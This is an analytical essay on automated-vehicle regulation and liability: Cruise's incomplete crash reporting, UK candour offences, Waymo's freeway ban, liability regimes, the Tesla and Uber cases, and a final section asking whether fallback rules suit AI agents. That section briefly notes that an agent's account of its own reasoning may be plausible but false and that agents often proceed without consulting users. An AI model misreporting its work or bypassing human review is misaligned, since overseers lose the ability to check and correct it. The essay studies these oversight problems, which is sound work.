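Cruise staff met state and federal officials on 3 October 2023, the day after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed the department ended with the car's first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had then tried to pull over. The department learned of the attempt from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise insisted it had shown the complete video.

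Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had played or tried to play the full video at meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it because they assumed the video would show it. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive the regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

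Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, and a bad connection does not explain that omission. The dragging was the only part of the incident that pointed to a dangerous fault in Cruise's software. An official who relied on the reports would have thought the car had hit the pedestrian and then stopped.

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
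|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of its deployment and driverless testing permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | A settlement of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | A penalty of $1.5 million and at least two years of closer reporting |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | A fine of $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report |

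The three payments come to just over $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after it, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors cited the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause, but it had taken away Cruise's main market for more than a year.

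The DMV had relied on two grounds, danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information, and either might have been enough. The second made it much harder for Cruise to return, because a regulator that has caught a company leaving out the worst part of a crash has less reason to trust what the company says about the repair.

Under California's present rules, misrepresenting safety information is still a ground for immediate suspension, and misleading information in any submission is a ground for suspension after 30 days' notice. The rule on sensor data would help less in a repeat of the Cruise case, because it guarantees data only from the half-minute before a collision, and the dragging came afterward. The department can ask for later data, but also requiring the company to keep the next few minutes would have added little burden and covered what Cruise left out.

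### British duties of candour

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act goes further by making it a crime for a company to withhold vehicle safety information it has to provide, or to give vehicle safety information that is false or misleading. Authorised self-driving entities and licensed operators will have to share safety information with the government and answer its formal demands. The company must nominate an individual who is responsible for the information and who can also be prosecuted.

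The maximum prison sentence is two years, or 14 years for the aggravated offence, which applies when somebody dies or is seriously injured in an incident connected with the false or missing information. A company that took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence has a defence.

Cruise's written reports would probably have fallen under the basic offence, since they omitted something that mattered a great deal to safety. The meetings are harder to judge, because Cruise tried to show the whole video but failed. The aggravated offence seems aimed at harm that follows the concealment, so it would have fitted better if Cruise had kept its cars running and a second person had been dragged while the regulators still did not know about the first.

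Personal liability is the most valuable part of this scheme. A large company can easily pay $2 million, but an executive who may go to prison has a strong reason to ask whether a crash report is complete before it goes out. Executives may respond by sending regulators everything, including thousands of pages that make the important one hard to find. A short form with a specific question about what the vehicle did *after* the collision would reduce that risk.

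None of these offences can restrain a robotaxi company until the authorisation and licensing schemes exist.

### The notice of noncompliance

Some of California's information about automated vehicles originates with police officers rather than the company. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see an apparent traffic violation by a car in autonomous mode. The officer records the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged.

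The manufacturer must send the notice or information about the incident to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer believed that the driving endangered others and marked the notice for priority review. The manufacturer does not have to explain or correct anything in that time. The department can then ask for more, including sensor data and the audio and video of the traffic stop. It can suspend a permit if the manufacturer fails to answer its formal requests.

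An officer who sees a violation without stopping the car sends copies of the notice to both the department and the manufacturer. An officer who does stop the car leaves the notice with the registration papers or hands it to a company employee at the scene, and does not have to send the department a copy. After a traffic stop, the department may therefore depend on the company to report its own violation. It is also unclear when a company "receives" a notice left in an empty car. Officers could solve both problems by always sending the department a copy.

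Neither the press nor the department appears to have reported any notices by early December 2026. The rules do not require anyone to publish them, so officers may well have issued some that went unreported.

### Taking away the motorway

Under the older rules, the California DMV's main enforcement tool was suspending a permit. It can now limit the size of a fleet in a given area, restrict the places, roads, weather and hours in which the cars may drive, or require a person in the vehicle. The DMV's announcement of the new rules also mentions speed, which the rules don't list separately, but their list is expressly incomplete.

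Normally the company gets 30 days' notice of a restriction on its deployment permit. The department can act at once, even if nobody has been hurt, when it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can finish investigating. The company has five days to request a hearing, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The department's director or an officer the director appoints conducts the hearing, so the department in effect reviews its own decision.

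In November 2026 the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction took effect on 11 November, and the department announced it on the 17th. It covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

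Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car. To resume freeway service, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The department has given no timetable. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, although California has no authority there. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), it had offered freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

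This fit the problem better than a full suspension would have. The known problem was on freeways, where a car that enters a work zone at high speed can kill somebody, and stopping the whole service would have removed many unrelated trips. A smaller penalty is also easier to impose early, because the regulator doesn't have to decide whether to shut a company down.

Even so, the state did not act especially early. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had paused freeway trips in May over the same problem and resumed them later in the year. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. The department let Waymo try its own fix and stepped in when that failed. That is defensible for a first attempt, but a regulator could have asked for proof that the fix worked before the cars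 returned to freeways.

### Is a company notice weaker than a driver's ticket?

A driver who runs a red light can expect a fine and a point on their record, and will lose their licence if they collect enough points. California's notice carries no automatic fine or points. The rules set no number of notices at which the department must act, so a company with 200 could in principle be in the same position as a company with two. A driver who has just been fined for the same mistake would understandably find this unfair.

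The reply is that a ticket is meant to make one person more careful, but a fine does not itself change how a company's software drives. Someone has to find the fault and change the code, and the correction then reaches every car. A notice lets the department demand the data needed to find the fault. The freeway restriction also shows that the department will take away something worth far more to a company than the price of a ticket.

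Parking fines, which go to the vehicle's owner and so need no driver, give this reply some support. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. The city issued roughly 11 a day in 2025 and 21 a day in 2026. Waymo's fleet was growing, so the cars may not have parked any worse. But the fines didn't stop the practice, and a company can treat $115 as the cost of a convenient pickup spot.

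The reply is weaker for routine violations that never look like an imminent hazard. If the department is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large employer, hundreds of notices could lead to nothing, and the public would not know. Fines at least don't depend on anyone deciding that a company deserves one. California has moved a little in this direction. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a new rule that penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, though that is a long delay when a building is on fire.

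California should probably use both automatic fines and notices backed by restrictions. Fines would suit violations that a company might otherwise find worth committing, while notices and restrictions suit faults that an engineer has to fix. The state should also publish the notices and report their number per mile driven, because raw totals would mislead. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 100 miles a day drives 36.5 million miles a year, as much as about 2,800 people who drive 13,000 miles each. If each of those people got one ticket every ten years, together they would get 280 a year. A company with 150 notices would then have about half the human rate, even though the total would look bad in a headline.

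## Liability for harm when fallback fails

When a fallback fails and someone is hurt, liability rules must determine who compensates the injured person and whether anyone should be punished. The party that pays need not be the one punished. An insurer can pay for a crash that was nobody's fault, but it can't take on its customer's criminal punishment, and a court can imprison people only if it finds them personally guilty.

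### Three ways to compensate the injured

German law places liability first on the vehicle's keeper. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz text, the keeper must compensate anyone the vehicle injures while in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The main defence is force majeure, which is narrow. It might cover a landslide but would not cover a software fault.

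Parliament has adapted this old rule to automation in two ways. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt from strict liability, but driverless vehicles operating autonomously are not. Without this exception, most walking-pace shuttles would have been exempt. The Act also doubles the usual caps, to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one event and €2 million for damaged property. If the injured people's claims total €15 million, each person receives two thirds of their claim. For paid passenger services, the €10 million cap rises by €600,000 for every injured passenger after the eighth, so a shuttle operator with 12 injured passengers could owe them up to €12.4 million. A claimant who can prove fault under general law may recover more than the caps allow.

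Section 18 makes the driver liable too, unless the driver was not at fault. A Level 3 driver who took over promptly when asked can therefore avoid personal liability, though the keeper still pays. A technical supervisor is not a driver, so a claimant must prove that the supervisor was careless. Germany's compulsory insurance act requires the keeper of a Level 4 vehicle to insure the supervisor as well, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

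In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay first if a car on the government's list of self-driving vehicles causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself. These insurance rules have been in force since April 2021. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. It may refuse to compensate a policyholder whose own injury resulted from tampering with the software or from ignoring an update they should have known was critical to safety, but it must still pay an injured pedestrian.

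American states mostly rely on fault and product liability. An injured person has to prove that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective, for example because a feasible alternative design would have been safer. Proving a software defect usually takes expert witnesses and access to the company's data. A lawyer may well pay for this when someone has died, but not when the only harm is minor damage to a car.

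The German and British rules are better for the injured person, who doesn't have to understand why the car failed. But the party that pays first often can't correct the software, and the manufacturer pays only if the insurer makes a claim against it. Still, an insurer with 200 similar claims can prove that a car has a defect much more easily than a single cyclist can.

### The new European rules on defective products

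Those recovery claims against manufacturers will soon be easier to prove in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive, the Europäische Union's *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the Europäische Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, corrected the date. The words "put into service" matter for robotaxis because a company may build cars for its own fleet without selling any.

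Germany has passed its law implementing the Directive, and it applies from 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the law as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. It covers standalone software, cloud services and AI systems, takes account of a manufacturer's ability to fix faults through updates after the sale, and exempts open-source software that is not developed or supplied commercially.

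Under the Directive, courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They must presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. This is a large change for somebody hit by a robotaxi, because the company holds almost all the evidence about why the car behaved as it did. The company can rebut these presumptions, so it still has a defence if it keeps good records.

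Driverless cars already on the market stay under the old rules, even if they crash in 2030, though a software update large enough to count as a substantial modification may bring a car under the new ones. It is unclear how far the Directive covers remote assistance centres. It treats a digital service as part of the product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, and the communication link fits that description well. Help from a human assistant looks more like an ordinary service, and the Directive doesn't cover services as such. In that case, a person injured because the assistant answered slowly would have to rely on strict liability or prove negligence.

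### One crash under three systems

Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger stops in a live lane at dusk because it can't interpret some plastic sheeting on the road. It switches on its hazard lights and requests help. The remote assistant, or in Germany the technical supervisor, is busy with other cars and takes three minutes to answer. Two minutes after the taxi stops, a woman driving her own car glances down at her satnav and hits the taxi from behind.

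Her injuries cost her 100,000 in the local currency, and the passenger's injuries cost 60,000, including 20,000 for pain and suffering. A court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the taxi's side and 40% to her.

| | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the passenger first | The taxi keeper's insurer, or the insurer of the woman's car | The taxi's insurer | The taxi company or the woman, after a settlement or judgment |
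| What the passenger must prove | That the operation of the vehicle caused the injury | That the taxi at least partly caused the accident while driving itself | Negligence or a defect |
| Who can recover afterwards | The insurer that paid, from the other insurer and from a manufacturer whose defect contributed | The taxi's insurer, from the woman, the manufacturer or the operator, if they were liable | A defendant that paid more than its share, from the others |
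| Evidence that matters most | Which side mainly caused the crash | For payment, whether the taxi was driving itself; for recovery, fault or a defect | Fault or a defect, from the start |

The taxi's German insurer could pay the passenger 60,000 and recover 24,000 from the woman's insurer. In Britain, the taxi's insurer could seek the same amount, though somebody might first argue that a stationary taxi isn't driving itself. That argument should fail, because the system was still in charge and no person was controlling the car.

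If the woman has no insurance and no money, the passenger still gets the full 60,000 from the taxi's insurer in Germany and Britain, but less in California. There, a defendant can be made to pay all of the financial losses but only its own share of the pain and suffering. The taxi company would owe 40,000 plus 60% of 20,000, which is 52,000.

The woman herself would receive 60,000 in all three places. In Virginia or Maryland she would probably get nothing from a negligence claim, because those states still bar most claimants who were even slightly at fault.

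Whether the late answer mattered still depends on when the woman arrived. If a prompt assistant would have answered within 30 seconds and the taxi needed another 15 to clear the lane, the taxi would have been gone well before she arrived, and the delay contributed to the crash. If she had arrived 20 seconds after the stop, no assistant could reasonably have answered in time to prevent the collision. The dispute would then be about where the taxi stopped and whether it could have reached the hard shoulder.

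The court therefore needs the times of the stop, the request, the answer and the impact. In Germany, the woman can get the keeper's stored data for her claim, but the statutory list does not expressly mention the vehicle's own requests for help, though these may fall under "system monitoring data". Germany should list the time of the request expressly, because it is the most important fact in a dispute about a late answer.

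German courts usually presume that a driver who hits another car from behind was too close, too fast or inattentive, so a driver who hits the stopped taxi would need evidence that its stop was unusual or avoidable. A vehicle's keeper can normally avoid sharing the loss with another keeper if the accident was unavoidable, but the Act excludes this defence when the accident resulted from a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment. The taxi's keeper therefore could not use the defence if a broken sensor caused the accident, however well the keeper had maintained the car.

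If the supervisor was careless, the insurer will rarely recover anything from them, because the same policy covers them. If the taxi company runs its own control room, the insurer would also be suing its own customer, so it is more likely to raise the premium instead. That may be enough to make a company with an understaffed control room hire more people, since its premium would otherwise be higher each year.

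### Benavides v. Tesla

American juries already divide responsibility between drivers and the makers of driving software, though the best-known case involved a Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

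McGee was legally the driver and had a duty to watch the road. Tesla argued that he was entirely at fault, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee.

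The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. It assigned Tesla $42.6 million of that and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The attorneys general of those three states asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce the $200 million punitive award only if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, because three times the full $129 million is more than $200 million. Using Tesla's share, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's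 case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

The Chamber objects that the verdict would in effect require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. This objection has some merit, because a jury that has just heard about one death is badly placed to decide what every car needs. But Tesla chose where Autopilot would work and how closely it would monitor the driver, and McGee could not change either of those things.

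The case makes it harder to argue that a person's duty to supervise relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility. That argument should be weaker still for a Level 3 car, whose user may lawfully look away. But the case doesn't establish that makers of Level 2 systems will usually pay. Two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

### Treating the computer as a driver

*Benavides* took more than four years from lawsuit to verdict, and few claimants could afford to litigate that long for an injury like a broken arm. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman proposed a cheaper route in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). The law would treat the automated system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would be liable.

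Under the proposal, if a robotaxi ran a red light and hit a car, the claimant would only have to prove that the light was red. They wouldn't need an engineer to find the faulty code, just as claimants don't have to explain what went wrong in a human driver's brain. In the taxi crash, the question would be whether a careful driver would have stopped in the lane for plastic sheeting and stayed there for two minutes. Most juries could answer that without much help. The same claim would also cover the late answer, since a careful driver doesn't sit in a live lane waiting for advice.

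The main criticism of Widen and Koopman's rule is that human driving is the wrong standard for software. A system might prevent nine crashes that humans would have caused, then cause one that any human would have avoided. The rule would make the manufacturer pay for that one and give it no credit for the nine. The tort scholar Mark Geistfeld had argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that every car running the same software in effect has the same driver, so the law should assess the performance of the whole fleet.

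Fleet data are certainly the better guide to whether a regulator should allow automated vehicles on the road, but they are a much weaker reason to deny compensation to someone injured by one. A human driver who injures someone by running a red light still has to pay, even after thirty years of careful driving. A company that saves money by replacing drivers can insure against the same risk, and if its cars crash much less often, it will pay less in total.

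The human standard may also excuse a manufacturer when its car fails to avoid a crash that no human could have avoided but a well-designed computer could, for example by using radar in fog. Critics mention this gap less, and claimants would still need product liability for those cases.

### The Uber prosecution

Widen and Koopman's proposal concerns financial liability. Criminal courts, however, have to find someone who was personally to blame. After the first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car, they convicted the person in the driver's seat.

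On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph (71 km/h), the car was then roughly 110 metres from her, which was more than enough distance to stop.

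The software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each change made it discard her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When it finally detected the danger, it waited another second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

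The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, as she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing little to counter the boredom of watching a car that mostly drives well. Uber had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones.

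Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, eight months before the Board published its findings about the company, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

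The charge against Vasquez is easy to defend, since watching the road was her whole job. It is harder to defend charging her but not Uber's managers, who had decided how many people would watch, for how long and with what checks.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had a name for this pattern. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for a crash and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The argument runs roughly as follows:

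1. In a highly automated system, many people share control of what happens, including designers and managers who made their decisions years earlier.
2. Automation leaves the operator with monitoring and rare emergencies, which people do badly, especially when they get little practice.
3. The public and the courts still look for an individual who was in control, and the operator is the most visible candidate.
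4. The operator therefore receives more blame than their actual control justifies.
5. This makes the rest of the system look sound, so the people who could improve it come under less pressure to do so.

There is some experimental support for the fourth step. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues base the title's finding on people's judgments of hypothetical crashes, so it is evidence only of what people say in a survey. *Benavides* points partly the other way, because the jury heard that McGee was looking for his phone and still found Tesla one-third responsible.

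A more serious objection is that some operators deserve the blame. Vasquez could have put her phone away, as thousands of test operators have. If the law excused everyone who found monitoring dull, operators would have less reason to pay attention. Elish can reply that her complaint is about the proportion of blame, and that the law can blame the operator for looking away and also blame the company for expecting one person to watch an empty road for hours. But her argument then needs a way to measure how much control an operator had, and she doesn't supply one, so any operator could claim to be a crumple zone.

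Immunity rules avoid the need to measure a user's control by fixing in advance when immunity ends. British law will assume that the user-in-charge had no control over the car's driving until the transition period ends, so users will not have to show how much they had. This blocks the fourth step for ordinary users. Blocking the fifth takes more, because the user's immunity puts pressure on the company only if a regulator uses its powers to investigate and penalise it.

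The British rule would not have helped Vasquez, who was testing an unfinished system and had a duty to watch it. Nor does it cover a remote assistant, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle. Under German law, if the woman in the taxi crash had died, a prosecutor could have investigated the technical supervisor for negligent homicide. The keeper's insurance would have paid the damages, but the supervisor would still have borne any conviction. The prosecutor could not have charged the taxi company, because German criminal law applies only to natural persons, though the authorities could have fined it.

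That supervisor fits Elish's description better than Vasquez does. They may have been handling several stopped cars at once, in a control room where someone else had set the staffing level. A court might acquit them for that reason, but only after an investigation that could last years. The defence the Law Commission proposed for remote drivers would suit supervisors and assistants too, because it depends on what a competent and careful person could have done in the same circumstances. Under that defence, a log showing thirty requests waiting ahead of the taxi's would protect the employee and lead investigators to whoever had set the staffing level.

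## Whether driving rules can be carried over to AI agents

Suppose an online shop tells an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database. At 2 a.m. on Sunday, with the move half done and its human supervisor asleep, the agent finds 4,000 records in a format it does not recognise. New orders are already going into the new database, so stopping would leave the shop's records split between two systems, but carrying on might ruin the 4,000 records.

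The maker of a driverless car in Germany must plan for the moment when the car cannot go on and nobody answers. The argument for requiring the same of an agent's maker rests on six premises:

1. Somebody can describe the agent's permitted tasks in advance.
2. There is a safe state that the agent can reach alone.
3. The agent can recognise its own limits.
4. A competent person can answer its requests in time.
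5. The law can identify one responsible organisation.
6. Outsiders can observe and count its failures.

None of the six assumptions is perfectly true even of cars. If all six are true of AI agents, vehicle law carries over with few changes, but if one is false, the rules that depend on it would have no practical effect.

### Describing the task in advance

Engineers can specify a car's operational design domain because they can measure roads, speeds and weather. The task also varies little, because the car drives to an address someone else has chosen.

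Several researchers want similar domains for AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes one that covers the application and the people involved, and notes that AI auditors have given the idea little attention. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds authorisation and social limits such as privacy. In its example, a caregiver sends a robot run by a language model to three rooms. One room is restricted because of a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. A corridor is badly lit, so the robot may use it only below a set speed.

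Limits on a software agent can be firmer than limits on a car. If the shop withholds the password to its payment system, the agent can't log in to make payments, whereas a car that misjudges its position can drive out of its approved area. For agents that run scientific equipment, *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) suggests limits on the types of sample, the energy range and the movement of the machinery, with control returning to a person outside those limits.

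Knowing which tools an agent has is little help in predicting what it will do with them. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight got the highest rating for actions, which means their agents can run code and so do almost anything software can do. Even an agent that can only send email can send a polite reminder or a threat, and a password on the email account can't block the threat without also blocking the reminder.

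The premise therefore holds for agents with few tools and a narrow job, but not for general assistants. Regulators could make it hold for more agents by requiring restrictions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that firms must limit an agent by technical means, because a policy of reviewing its decisions is not enough. Such limits would make general agents less useful, since people buy them for jobs that nobody listed beforehand.

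### A safe state the agent can reach alone

A stationary car is usually less dangerous than a faulty moving one, but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a minimal risk condition is not a safe state if its risk is unacceptable.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) describes a counterpart for software that an AI rewrites: a "verified fallback", which is a tested version without AI that stays available. If the new version misbehaves, the system switches back, so the worst result should be no worse than the fallback's. This works only if the switch is reversible and does not corrupt data. The shop's agent does not meet that condition at two in the morning, because the old database lacks the orders placed since the move to the new one.

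Restoring a backup can sometimes undo damage done by an AI agent, whereas a car can't undo a collision. But this works only inside systems the agent controls, so a backup can't take back an email that a customer has read. In other jobs, stopping is itself a failure. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow to act.

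It also matters who the state is safe for. In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) compare human relations with automated vehicles and with agents, and distinguish six kinds: passive, deterministic, assistive, cooperative, competitive and confrontational. They conclude that one agent can have several of these relations at once, for instance by assisting a manager while competing with junior staff. They have not yet tested this preliminary scheme, but it points to a real difficulty, because a halt that protects the shop may harm a customer waiting for medicine. German vehicle law also takes third parties into account, but agents often can't detect them as cars usually can.

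Many tasks have a safe state, but it changes as the work proceeds. The shop's agent can stop safely before copying begins, but near the end, finishing may be safer than stopping.

### Recognising its own limits

The weakest premise is that a system can detect when it is approaching its limits, and much of the vehicle scheme depends on it. Cars can do this in part. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that detects an approaching limit and reduces what the car attempts before it becomes unsafe. Cruise's software had no such warning when it misread the collision in San Francisco.

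Some of an agent's limits are easy to detect. An ordinary program can check whether the agent has overspent its budget, failed a test or run for too long, without relying on the agent's judgement. Bensalem and colleagues put such checks in a separate layer, which gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent is still operating in the conditions it was certified for. That layer also sets which tools the agent may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

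Errors of interpretation leave no such trace. If the shop's agent wrongly decides that the 4,000 records are duplicates and deletes them, it has stayed within its budget and permissions. Tan considers it harder for a system to assess its own competence at a task than to be competent at it. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* warns of confident errors outside the training data and recommends that tests penalise agents that fail to fall back. This is sensible, though the tests can cover only situations that the testers have thought of.

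### A person who can answer in time

Agents have an advantage here. A Level 3 driver may have ten seconds, but a half-copied database can often wait until breakfast.

Understanding what has happened is the harder part. A driver who looks up sees the road, but the shop's supervisor would have to reconstruct six hours of work, or 2,160 steps at one every ten seconds. The agent can summarise them, but then the supervisor relies on the system they are meant to check. Reed and colleagues warn that an AI's account of its own reasoning may be plausible but false. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information make human judgement worse. Supervisors also have no equivalent of a driving licence to show who is competent.

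Agents often don't consult the user at all. Cihon and colleagues rated seven of the ten applications as never doing so. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent seek human input after every step, but a developer can add an automatic reply, and the agent may then continue after a delay. Without that reply, the agent stays blocked until somebody answers. The developer therefore decides what the agent does when nobody answers, whereas UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to stop if the driver doesn't respond. The sample is small and dates from early 2025, so it is better evidence of what developers can do than of what most agents do now.

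Tan recommends a tested fallback over handing work back to a person under time pressure, because the handback proved awkward in Level 3 cars. BMW and Mercedes's retreat from Level 3 gives this advice some support. Asking a person is still worthwhile, though, when an agent can safely wait.

### One responsible organisation

Vehicle law made this premise true by choosing somebody, such as the manufacturer in California.

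Regulators can do much the same with AI. Reed and colleagues examined online platform rules, data protection, British financial services and the EU's AI Act to see how far firms are responsible for an AI's autonomous acts. Where the law requires a result, a firm can rarely excuse itself by blaming the AI. When the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection authority rejected that argument. British financial rules also make certain senior managers personally responsible. In practice, regulators are more lenient with firms that followed guidance, so Reed and colleagues describe the real standard as closer to due diligence than to an absolute duty.

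It is harder to find an organisation that can also correct the fault. Waymo can update its whole fleet, but the shop could not retrain the model, even though it would answer for the lost records. The model may come from one company and the product from another that adapted it, and Reed and colleagues argue that nobody in such a chain has complete information. Reed and colleagues suggest reaching suppliers through contract terms, or supervising them directly, as British law allows for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Neither method covers a private person who downloads an open model and runs an agent at home.

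### Failures that outsiders can count

When a stuck robotaxi blocks a street, people complain, and regulators can calculate incidents per mile driven. An agent's failure may go unseen for months, though its records can be better than a car's because software can log every step. All ten applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected kept at least logs.

Even with logs, a rate of one failure per thousand tasks means little if some tasks rename a file and others move a database. Reed and colleagues also doubt that one breach shows whether an agent will repeat it, since its behaviour is hard to reproduce. They add that a firm that monitors closely produces evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to know about breaches. California's vehicle law addresses this incentive by requiring companies to report and letting police officers report too.

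Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation, and they cite the British standard of a careful and competent driver. This standard can work where people agree on what competent work looks like. For example, an experienced database administrator could judge whether the shop's agent should have stopped.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), published by the think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute, borrows most directly from vehicle law. It proposes five levels, from agents that do narrow tasks under close supervision to agents that decide and act almost alone. Liability would move to the developers as the user loses control, much as British law moves it away from the person in the driving seat. The shift starts at Level 3 according to the summary, but the main text leaves liability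 at Level 3 with the user. The paper also suggests insurance modelled on Britain's for self-driving cars.

Interface acknowledges that the comparison is limited because cars work in a more bounded domain, the British Act was untested, and no authority approves agents before use. It also sees a moral hazard if less control always means less liability, because a careless user could then escape blame by choosing the most autonomous agent available. It would therefore keep users responsible for choosing and overseeing an agent with care.

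Another problem with the model is that British law ties immunity to whether an authorised feature is engaged, not to a level of automation. Interface writes at one point that users are liable when they are "in charge", although "user-in-charge" is the Act's term for the person who has the immunity. Without an authorisation scheme for agents, every dispute about an agent would begin with an argument over its level.

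*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for agents that companies build for themselves. The last column below is an inference from the definitions.

| Level and role | What the user does | If the user falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Directs every action | The agent does nothing new |
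| 2, collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | The agent may finish its own share |
| 3, consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when asked | The agent must wait or guess |
| 4, approver | Approves actions in specified risky situations | Unclear, and most dangerous if silence counts as consent |
| 5, observer | Monitors | Nothing changes |

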